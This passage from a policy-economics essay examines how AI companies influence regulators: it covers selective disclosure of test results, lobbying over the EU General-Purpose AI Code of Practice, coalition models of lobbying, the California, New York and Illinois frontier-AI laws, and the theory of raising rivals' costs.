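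More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. These were 13 civil-society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. In the study's table, 40% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. This contradicts the statement in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. About 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to work that had not passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities, though the figure for businesses rests on only 117 citations.

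### Few citations, or little evidence?

Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which an industry gains control of an agency's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information it supplies. Tran and colleagues found little support for this in comments alone, since businesses cited sources less than most other groups did. It is much harder to tell from citations whether companies withhold evidence, because a company that cites little may have little to cite or may be holding results back.

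The count also misses unpublished test results, the evidence that agencies most need from developers. A company that described such a test in its comment without a link or footnote would have added nothing to its total, and the team would have removed any spreadsheet of results it attached. The study did not examine the contents of the websites that businesses cited, so some may have held the businesses' own technical reports. "Business" covers every kind of company, so the averages may not describe frontier developers. The analysis by kind of source lists 26 dockets instead of 40, although it includes all 2,664 comments.

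Tran and colleagues go further, calling businesses "issue advocates", who narrow officials' choices, and civil-society groups "honest brokers", who widen them. The evidence for these labels is weak because a group that cites twenty papers in support of one policy is still an advocate, and the data do not record which policies the commenters supported. The study also could not measure whether the citations affected officials' decisions, because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation.

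### What policy experts saw companies do

Earlier evidence on withheld information comes from 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

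| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials privately, hold dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Information overload | Send more than officials can assess | 1 |

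The only mention of overload was about the many industry comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses did not flood agencies with sources.

The experts gave several examples of how companies manage information. A researcher at a European think tank pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The leader of an American think tank described companies "slow-walking" their answers to official inquiries and publicising hand-picked examples of responsible use. An AI ethics researcher recalled companies saying they had no information about how their data suppliers treated workers.

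The counts reflect what a small group of experts considered important, not how often companies did these things. The interviewers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also named the channels in advance, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about its influence.

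### When silence reveals bad news

Officials can't check a company's claim that light rules are enough, so the company can make it whether or not it's true. But if officials can repeat a company's test or punish a forged report, the company can't gain by lying about the result, though it can still withhold it.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon. If officials know that the developer has run the test, they can infer from its silence that the model can help, because the developer would have published a result showing that it can't. The same reasoning applies when results vary by degree. The developer with the best result publishes it, so officials infer that the silent developers have worse results. The developer with the next-best result then publishes too, and so on until only the one with the worst stays silent. Paul Milgrom set out this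 argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

The argument fails if the developer may have no result, because an official then can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a result or never ran the test. A company with a bad result can therefore pass for one with none. Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). The data-supplier example fits this case if officials find it plausible that the companies never asked.

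Let *q* be the probability that a developer holds a result. A share 1 − *q* of developers are silent because they have no result, and a share *q*/2 are silent because their result is bad, which adds up to 1 − *q*/2. All the dangerous models, half of the total, belong to silent developers. After silence, the probability that the model is dangerous is therefore

(1/2) / (1 − *q*/2) = 1 / (2 − *q*)

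For 100 developers, the numbers are:

| | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a good result | 15 | 40 | 50 |
| Silent, hiding a bad result | 15 | 40 | 50 |
| Silent, never tested | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Probability that a silent developer's model is dangerous | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1 |

At *q* = 0.3, silence barely raises the probability above officials' initial 0.5. At *q* = 0.8, silence is strong evidence, though a third of the silent developers are hiding nothing.

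Suppose officials block a model's release if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 0.7. At *q* = 0.3, they let every silent developer release its model, so all 50 dangerous models reach the public, including 15 whose developers knew they were dangerous. At *q* = 0.8, officials block the models of all 60 silent developers. This stops every dangerous model, but also 10 harmless ones that their developers had not tested. Those 10 developers now have a reason to test, which raises *q* further. At *q* = 0.3, they have no such reason because officials allow the release of untested models.

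### What a duty to test and report changes

If a law required every developer to run the test, *q* would be 1. Officials could then treat silence as a bad result, even if the law did not require developers to publish, as long as developers obeyed the law and officials understood what silence implied.

A duty to report is weaker without a duty to test. If 30 of the 100 developers test their models, officials learn about 15 dangerous models but miss another 35 among the 70 left untested. The duty may also discourage testing, because a developer that doesn't test has no bad result to report. France proposed an exemption for the EU AI Act that a company would have lost if it had reasons to expect misuse, and OpenAI identified a similar flaw in it.

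With both duties, officials learn about all 50 dangerous models without having to infer anything from a company's silence. Companies could still dispute what a result means or how strict the rule should be, but they could no longer omit the result to help their case. They would also have more reason to lobby over which tests the law prescribes.

Repeated testing could undermine both duties. If a dangerous model passes an unreliable test half the time by chance, a developer that runs the test five times has a 97% chance of at least one pass. If the developer has to report only one run, it can report a pass. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to report every run. The reporting duties that California and New York have enacted do not require this.

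### When the experts work for the developers

Tests can't answer some questions about a new technology, such as how it will change society over decades. On those questions, officials have to rely on experts, many of whom work for companies that want to sell the technology. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) studied whether officials learn more when more of these companies compete.

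In the model, an established firm and several newcomers have each developed a product from a new technology, and a regulator decides whether to allow it. The firms know how good every product would be, but the regulator doesn't. Only the firm with the best product makes a profit.

If the established firm is the only developer, the regulator can follow its advice. The firm already earns money from an older product, so it recommends the new technology only if that would be an improvement, which is also what the regulator wants. A newcomer earns nothing until the technology is approved, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even if its product is harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from the newcomer's recommendation.

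Competition makes the established firm's advice less useful, because the firm then also opposes good technologies that would let a newcomer overtake it. Suppose each new product has an even chance of being better than the old one, and the regulator approves the technology only if the established firm recommends it.

| Firms developing the technology | Chance that the best new product beats the old one | Chance that she approves |
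|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |

In Krishna and Morgan's model of expert advice, a second adviser with the same bias adds nothing. In the model discussed here, extra firms make the regulator worse off, at least while she would refuse approval without good advice. Once enough firms compete, the best product is so likely to be good that she approves unless advised against it. The newcomers' silence can then be informative, because a newcomer that would win always asks for approval. If none asks, the regulator knows that the established firm would win. If that firm still opposes the technology, its new product must be worse than its old one.

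These results hold only if the firms' claims are cheap talk, and Callander and Li say their model does not apply where firms can pass on hard information. A duty to test would therefore remove the problem for any danger that a test can measure. The model also assumes that a firm with nothing to gain stays silent. Without this assumption, other outcomes are possible, including one in which all the firms tell the truth.

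The result for a single firm also depends on the assumption that a harmful product earns less than the old one, which fits AI poorly. A popular AI model could earn its developer a great deal while helping criminals break into other people's computers. The developer would then want approval when the public did not, and the regulator could not safely follow the developer's advice even if the developer had no competitors.

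### Required trials

Developers who sincerely overestimate the safety of their models can also mislead officials without hiding anything. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) looks for a rule that works when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and only they know by how much. In the paper's model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users first. Much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer.

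One option is to charge the developer for any harm that occurs. This works if the developer and society expect the same amount of harm. But suppose society expects $100 million of harm, while the developer expects $20 million and would earn $50 million. The developer releases the algorithm because it expects to profit, even though society expects the harm to exceed the developer's earnings.

A tax based on the regulator's own forecast can correct the decision on full release, but not the size of the trial. More optimistic developers want to include more users in the trial, so no single tax is right for all of them. If the regulator adjusted the tax to what each developer said it believed, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

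Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs. The regulator limits the number of users in a trial, looks at the results, and either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. In the model, this achieves the best outcome for society even if the developer could not pay for all the harm, a weakness of relying on liability in the SB 1047 debate. Without the rule, the developer would either have run a trial or released the algorithm to everyone, so the rule matters mainly because it keeps the first release small.

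The result requires everyone to see what happened in the trial. If the developer ran the trial and could hide bad results, the regulator would again have to interpret its silence, so the developer must also have a duty to report. The theoretical model also includes only one developer and assumes that withdrawing an algorithm ends the harm. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a Llama model that people have already downloaded. The regulator would therefore have to require that the trial of such a model take place on the company's servers before anyone could download it.

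## The EU Code of Practice: what officials learn when firms speak together or apart

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies tried to shape it through workshops, private meetings and lobby papers, and then had to decide whether to sign it. They took a common position at some points and spoke for themselves at others. Officials may learn more from joint positions or from separate ones, depending on how much the companies' wishes differ from the public's.

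### What the Code adds to the Act

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail on how. Technical standards should eventually provide that detail. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the Code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies write those standards. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

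A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it would concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance some other way. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, Arab48 reports, though models already on the market in August 2025 have an extra year to comply.

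### Who wrote it and who had access

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, appointed them to chair four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on each draft at online meetings or in writing, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft, in November 2024, received 354 written responses.

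Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs because they are the Code's main addressees, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The AI Office promised to send minutes to everyone taking part in the drafting.

Two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected to this arrangement. They interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobby papers for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and found that US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. At the general meetings, civil-society groups could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them. Civil-society groups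 got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible. Some sources said they never received the promised minutes.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which offered developers workshops in addition to the general meetings. The Commission had a reasonable case for these workshops, since developers knew most about the models and would have to carry out the measures, but that doesn't explain why the other participants waited until March 2025 for a workshop. Google had complained in January that other groups heavily outweighed developers. Those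 groups did heavily outnumber developers, but they didn't have more access to the chairs.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaign groups had also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of these consultancies, Wavestone, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI products. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and summarised comments.

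### How the safety chapter changed

The second draft, in December 2024, would have required developers to test for and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and a loss of human control, but let them choose whether to examine "additional risks", including harm to democracy and the environment. Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the systemic risks to the additional ones. Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes.

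The third draft, in March 2025, included the change that Google and Microsoft had requested. Developers would have to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes members of the European Parliament who protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act.

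The final text has ten safety and security commitments, partly because the experts merged some earlier ones. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company writes its own safety framework and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify to the AI Office.

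The change on discrimination came after the companies asked for it, but the companies also had a legal argument that the chairs could check. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and much simpler software can also discriminate against job applicants. The same definition mentions effects on fundamental rights, so the members of Parliament had a legal argument too. The lobby papers show what Google and Microsoft wanted, but not whether the chairs yielded to pressure or found the companies' reading more convincing.

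### Who signed

The companies explained their decisions in July 2025, mostly in public statements.

| Company | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | To provide capable and secure AI in Europe |
| Anthropic | Signed | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Signed | To give Europeans access to secure AI tools, despite concerns about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets |
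| Microsoft | Signed | Wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's contact with industry |
| Mistral | Signed | Gave little public explanation |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Supports AI safety, but considers the other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules overreach |
| Meta | Refused | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

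Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Smaller companies account for the difference, and none of the seven companies in the table had changed its position.

### What a signature reveals

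All seven companies have to obey the Act, so signing the Code shows only which way of complying a company prefers. Suppose following the Code would cost a developer $10 million a year, and proving compliance another way would cost $14 million. It would sign, even if it would rather have no Act. Suppose another developer would pay $12 million under the Code and $9 million otherwise, but gains $15 million from the public trust that the Act creates. It would refuse to sign, even though it benefits from the Act overall.

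Mistral shows that the first case is realistic. It signed the Code in the same month that its chief executive joined the call to "stop the clock" on the Act. Signing also brought a benefit unrelated to safety, because signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office said developers would need exceptional circumstances to rely on the argument that their model adds little to existing risks. A signatory at the meeting can object to such an interpretation, or at least learn of it early.

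xAI's choice is more informative because it treated the chapters differently. It evidently found the safety chapter a convenient way to comply and the copyright chapter an inconvenient one. Meta could have made the same choice, so copyright alone can't explain its refusal. It may have objected to the safety measures themselves, especially as it had released open models that others could modify. It may also have expected to negotiate better terms outside the Code, or hoped that pressure from the US government would weaken the Act. By refusing, it made its earlier threat look less like a bluff.

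That threat mattered during the drafting because the Commission would have failed if few developers signed the code. One civil-society participant told the campaigners that officials would therefore give companies "enough to get them to sign". The Commission's main defence was that a company that refused to sign would still be subject to the same law, but with less guidance.

Signing the Code is also weak evidence that a company follows it. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures, Arab48 reports. The requests did not imply that the companies had broken the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about recent safety incidents. In an open letter, three policy groups, joined by some researchers and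 members of Parliament, argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to develop the ability to check what developers say about their computing power and test results.

### Why a biased company should have some freedom

The Code combines duties that developers can't avoid with freedom in how to carry them out. Martimort and Semenov (2008), in *The Informational Effects of Competition and Collusion in Legislative Politics*, explain why a legislature might want this combination even when it distrusts the companies. In their model, lobbies make no payments, unlike those in the model of election spending. Each lobby knows which rule it would prefer and reports that preference, truthfully or not. The legislature commits beforehand to how the rule will depend on the reports. It has to balance a rigid rule, which no company can manipulate, against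 a flexible one, which can use what companies know.

The simplest case, which Martimort and Semenov credit to Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano (1991), has one company. As in the cheap-talk example, only the company knows the best strictness for the public, *s*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The company's bias is now 0.2, so it wants a rule of *s* − 0.2. The legislature could fix the rule at 0.5, or it could set a minimum of 0.2, called a floor, and let the company choose any rule at or above it.

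With the floor, a company that knows *s* is 0.9 chooses 0.7. One that knows *s* is 0.3 would like 0.1 but has to accept 0.2. In general, the company chooses the floor when *s* is below 0.4, and *s* − 0.2 when it is higher. The expected squared error has one part for each range:

∫₀^0.4 (0.2 − *s*)² d*s* + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.005 + 0.024 = 0.029

| What the legislature does | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
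| Fixes the rule at 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Listens to the company without committing itself (cheap talk) | 0.061 |
| Lets the company choose any rule from 0 upwards | 0.035 |
| Sets a floor at 0.2 and lets the company choose above it | 0.029 |

Some freedom helps because the company's choice rises and falls with *s*. A fixed rule can miss the best one by as much as 0.5, when *s* is 0 or 1. A company free to choose above the floor never misses by more than 0.2, and the legislature knows in which direction it will err when it chooses a rule above the floor. The floor corrects part of the bias when the company wants the lightest rules. It is right on average, since *s* averages 0.2 in the cases where the company ends up at the floor.

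The best floor equals the company's bias, so a more biased company gets less freedom. At a bias of 0.4, the floor is 0.4 and the error is 0.075, slightly smaller than under the fixed rule. At 0.5 or more, the company should have no freedom. In the cheap-talk model, a company's advice becomes useless at a bias of 0.25. The floor remains useful at a higher bias because the legislature has promised not to use the company's information to make the rule stricter, so the company can reveal more.

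The AI Act is somewhat like the floor in the model, and companies' own safety frameworks are somewhat like the choice above it. In the model, however, the legislature can see and enforce the rule a company chooses. If a company writes a demanding framework and ignores it, its practice may fall below the floor, which is why the open letter's request for independent checks matters.

### Two companies: separately or as a coalition

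The full model has two lobbies, here two companies, each with its own preferred strictness. The two preferences are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The legislature wants the average of the two preferences plus a gap, *δ*, because it also considers the rest of the public, which wants stricter rules. The legislature knows *δ* but neither company's preference.

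If the companies report separately and *δ* is 0.2, the best continuous rule follows whichever company wants the stricter rule, but it never falls below 0.4 and exceeds 0.9 only if both companies want more than that. Suppose one company wants 0.4 and the other 0.8. The rule is then 0.8, which is what the legislature wants (the companies' average, 0.6, plus *δ*). Neither company can gain by lying, because the one that wants 0.8 already has it and the other can't lower the rule by asking for less.

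In what Martimort and Semenov call a strong coalition, the two companies share their true preferences with each other and then press for the average. The legislature again sets a floor, now 0.58, and lets the coalition choose above it. In the example the coalition chooses 0.6, which is 0.2 too light. The legislature no longer learns that one of the companies would have accepted a much stricter rule.

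But if *δ* is 0, the legislature wants exactly the average, so it can let the coalition decide and get 0.6. Separate reports would be less useful, because a rule that used both to work out the average would give each company a reason to exaggerate. The best available rule with separate reports gives 0.5 in this example.

In a weak coalition, members hide their preferences from each other. An intermediary, such as a consulting firm, organises the coalition and charges them for it. A company that could accept strict rules has the most to gain from a deal, and the intermediary may charge it more if it admits this, so members pretend to want lighter rules than they do. To limit what it must concede to them, the intermediary presses for a rule below their true average. If the average is 0.8, the coalition acts as if it were 0.6.

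The formulas in the paper give the following expected squared errors for the legislature.

| Gap between the legislature and the companies' average (*δ*) | One fixed rule | Separate reports | Strong coalition | Weak coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.041 |

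The legislature does better with a strong coalition when the gap is below about 0.11, and with separate reports when the gap is larger. (Proposition 4 in the working paper reverses this ranking, but the abstract and conclusion have it right.) A weak coalition is always worse than both. When the gap is 0.5 or more, the legislature should ignore the companies and set a fixed rule.

Companies and the legislature sometimes benefit from different arrangements. Both do better with a strong coalition when the gap is small and with companies speaking separately when it is large, but the coalition continues to benefit companies at gaps where it no longer benefits the legislature. At a gap of 0.2, for example, the companies gain by combining, while the legislature would learn more by hearing them separately. Companies' choice to speak together therefore doesn't show that officials benefit.

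### Joint papers and private meetings

The identical wording from Google and Microsoft suggests that the two companies coordinated their positions on discrimination, so the chairs should not have counted their papers as two independent opinions. The wording doesn't show whether their coalition was strong or weak. Martimort and Semenov expect strong coalitions where the same organisations have worked together for years, as in American transport associations. AI developers compete fiercely and guard their plans, so a joint paper may well come from a weak coalition and overstate how much its members oppose a rule. Officials could have asked each company separately which duties it could accept. If Microsoft already tested its models for discrimination, it might have minded the duty less than the shared text implied.

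The gap between what companies and the public want varies between parts of the Code. Both probably want similar things from a standard form for describing a model, so a joint industry proposal could save time and reflect what companies know. On discrimination, civil-society groups considered one check essential, but the companies wanted to make it optional. Under the model, separate reports are better for a dispute of that kind.

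This gives some support to the private meetings that campaigners criticised. A company may tell officials in private what it would not say in front of rivals, including that it could live with a stricter rule. The developers' workshops were less suited to this because competitors were in the room. But the advantage depends on officials committing in advance to how they will use the answers. Otherwise the company has good reason to ask for the lightest rule, even if it could accept a stricter one. Nothing in the Commission's account of the drafting suggests that officials made such a commitment, and the chairs rewrote the text after each round of comments.

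The model also doesn't justify leaving civil society out. It assumes the legislature already knows how much stricter a rule the rest of the public wants. In practice officials must learn this, partly from groups such as Article 19, which defends freedom of expression and took part in the drafting. If officials hear mostly from developers, they may underestimate the gap and set the floor too low. Publishing the requests companies make in private meetings, with trade secrets removed, would let other groups respond and keep most of the benefit of hearing companies separately.

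Two of the model's assumptions also fit AI companies imperfectly. The first is that the companies' preferences are independent, but companies that train similar models under the same law probably want similar rules. Martimort and Semenov expect that strongly correlated preferences would favour a coalition, since separate reports then add little. The second is that both companies lean the same way. Martimort and Semenov conjecture that separate reports would be better if one company wanted a stricter rule than the public did and the other a lighter one. Officials therefore probably had more to learn from separate reports by Anthropic and Meta, which disagreed over SB 1047, than from separate reports by Google and Microsoft.

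Companies also issue joint statements after a law is in force. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised mechanisms for shutting down their models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call lacked effective enforcement. Officials can learn from a joint pledge which terms all four companies would accept, but not whether any of them would have accepted more.

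## State transparency laws: compliance costs and rivals' costs

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois each passed a narrower law on frontier models. These laws mainly require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic supported all three, and OpenAI eventually did too. Critics suspect that large developers like such laws because the laws burden competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Whether the critics are right depends on which companies the laws cover and what those companies were already doing.

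### The three laws

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its full duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

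A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, but it chooses its own standards. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act originally resembled SB 1047, but Governor Hochul's changes brought it close to SB 53. It allows 72 hours to report an incident and, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 largely follows the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but adds a yearly independent outside audit.

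| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Revenue line for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

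The Illinois fines and revenue threshold come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety* (2026), and the two starting dates come from Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois protects whistleblowers more strongly than California does. It cites an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, but California's SB 53 already requires all three.

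Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*, call the state laws an emerging patchwork. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. The second description seems more accurate, because a developer could probably meet most of the duties in all three states with one set of documents.

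### What companies asked for and what changed

In July 2025 an Assembly committee strengthened SB 53 by adding yearly audits (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The audits would have begun in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop. The committee also exempted companies with revenue under $100 million, to spare start-ups.

By September lawmakers had dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They had also allowed companies to keep their assessments of internally used models from the public. Lawmakers made these changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a lobby's letter and a law, though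 the analysis does not identify which opponents prompted the changes. Lawmakers also made the bill stricter in one respect, lowering the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 in July to more than 50.

The opponents were mostly trade associations. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, among others. Google and Meta belong to CCIA, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Members may not share every position of their association, though, and Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz wrote on X that the law could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies.

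OpenAI wanted California to accept commitments the company had already made elsewhere. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had committed to both, so the proposal would have spared it most new state duties. Meta had refused the Code, so it would have needed a federal agreement. The final law has a much narrower exemption, which lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the state has found the federal one at least roughly as strict.

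Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. It also asked for more than the bill contained, including more detail about companies' tests and letting regulators update the rules. Legislators had just removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered.

New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Springfield Business Journal reports that the state still required a single audit, but Davis Wright Tremaine and Latham & Watkins say the law requires none. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law when Hochul signed it, and Leading the Future also supported it.

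Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI bill over TechNet's objection that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic still supported the bill, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). An OpenAI representative had told a state Senate committee in April that the company still preferred federal leadership but was open to a coordinated approach by the states. StateScoop reported that Anthropic, after the signing, praised the law for pairing transparency with "independent verification". The two companies' support may have helped the audit requirement survive, but the House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators opposed it, so the bill might have passed without their support.

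### How much the laws added to voluntary practice

SB 53's sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise said the bill codified commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made. But the law changed what happens when a company stops keeping such a commitment.

| Subject | Before SB 53 | What SB 53 added |
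|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had published one | Fines for not following it; reasons for any major change within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | Several developers published one, often called a system card | A deadline, no later than the release, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Each company decided what to disclose | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
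| Serious incidents | Each company decided what to disclose | Reports within 15 days or 24 hours |
| Employees who report dangers | Company policy and general employment law | A specific ban on retaliation and an anonymous channel |

For a company that already published a framework and system cards, most of the extra cost probably came from keeping records and having lawyers check that the company did what it had publicly promised. The Illinois audit goes further because no major developer had a comparable yearly check of its whole framework. But the auditor judges only whether the company followed its own standards, not whether those standards are good enough.

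### How a costly rule can raise a company's profit

A company can gain from a rule that raises its costs if the rule raises a competitor's costs more. *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (Oliver Williamson, 1968) describes how large American coal companies agreed to high wages for the whole industry. The wages hurt smaller competitors more because they used fewer machines and more workers. Steven Salop and David Scheffman developed the general theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983).

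Suppose two developers sell similar AI services and each chooses how much to supply. The price is 1 minus their total output, and every unit costs either firm 0.10. Firm 1 earns (1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *c*₁)*q*₁, where *q* is output and *c* is unit cost. Its best output is (1 − *q*₂ − *c*₁)/2, and Firm 2's has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives

*q*₁ = (1 − 2*c*₁ + *c*₂) / 3

and each firm's profit is the square of its output. A safety rule now adds 0.02 to Firm 1's unit cost and 0.06 to Firm 2's.

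| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 0.300 | 0.307 |
| Firm 1's profit | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Firm 2's output | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| Price | 0.400 | 0.427 |

Firm 2 cuts its output, which raises the price by more than Firm 1's extra cost. In the formula, *c*₁ counts twice and *c*₂ once, so Firm 1 gains only if Firm 2's cost rises more than twice as much as its own. If both costs rose by 0.02, each firm's profit would fall to 0.086. With five firms, a firm gains if its rivals' costs rise on average more than 1.25 times as much as its own.

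Customers pay more and buy less. Their loss and the fall in the firms' combined profit total about 0.030, so the rule is good for the public only if it prevents more harm than that, but Firm 1 gains 0.004 either way.

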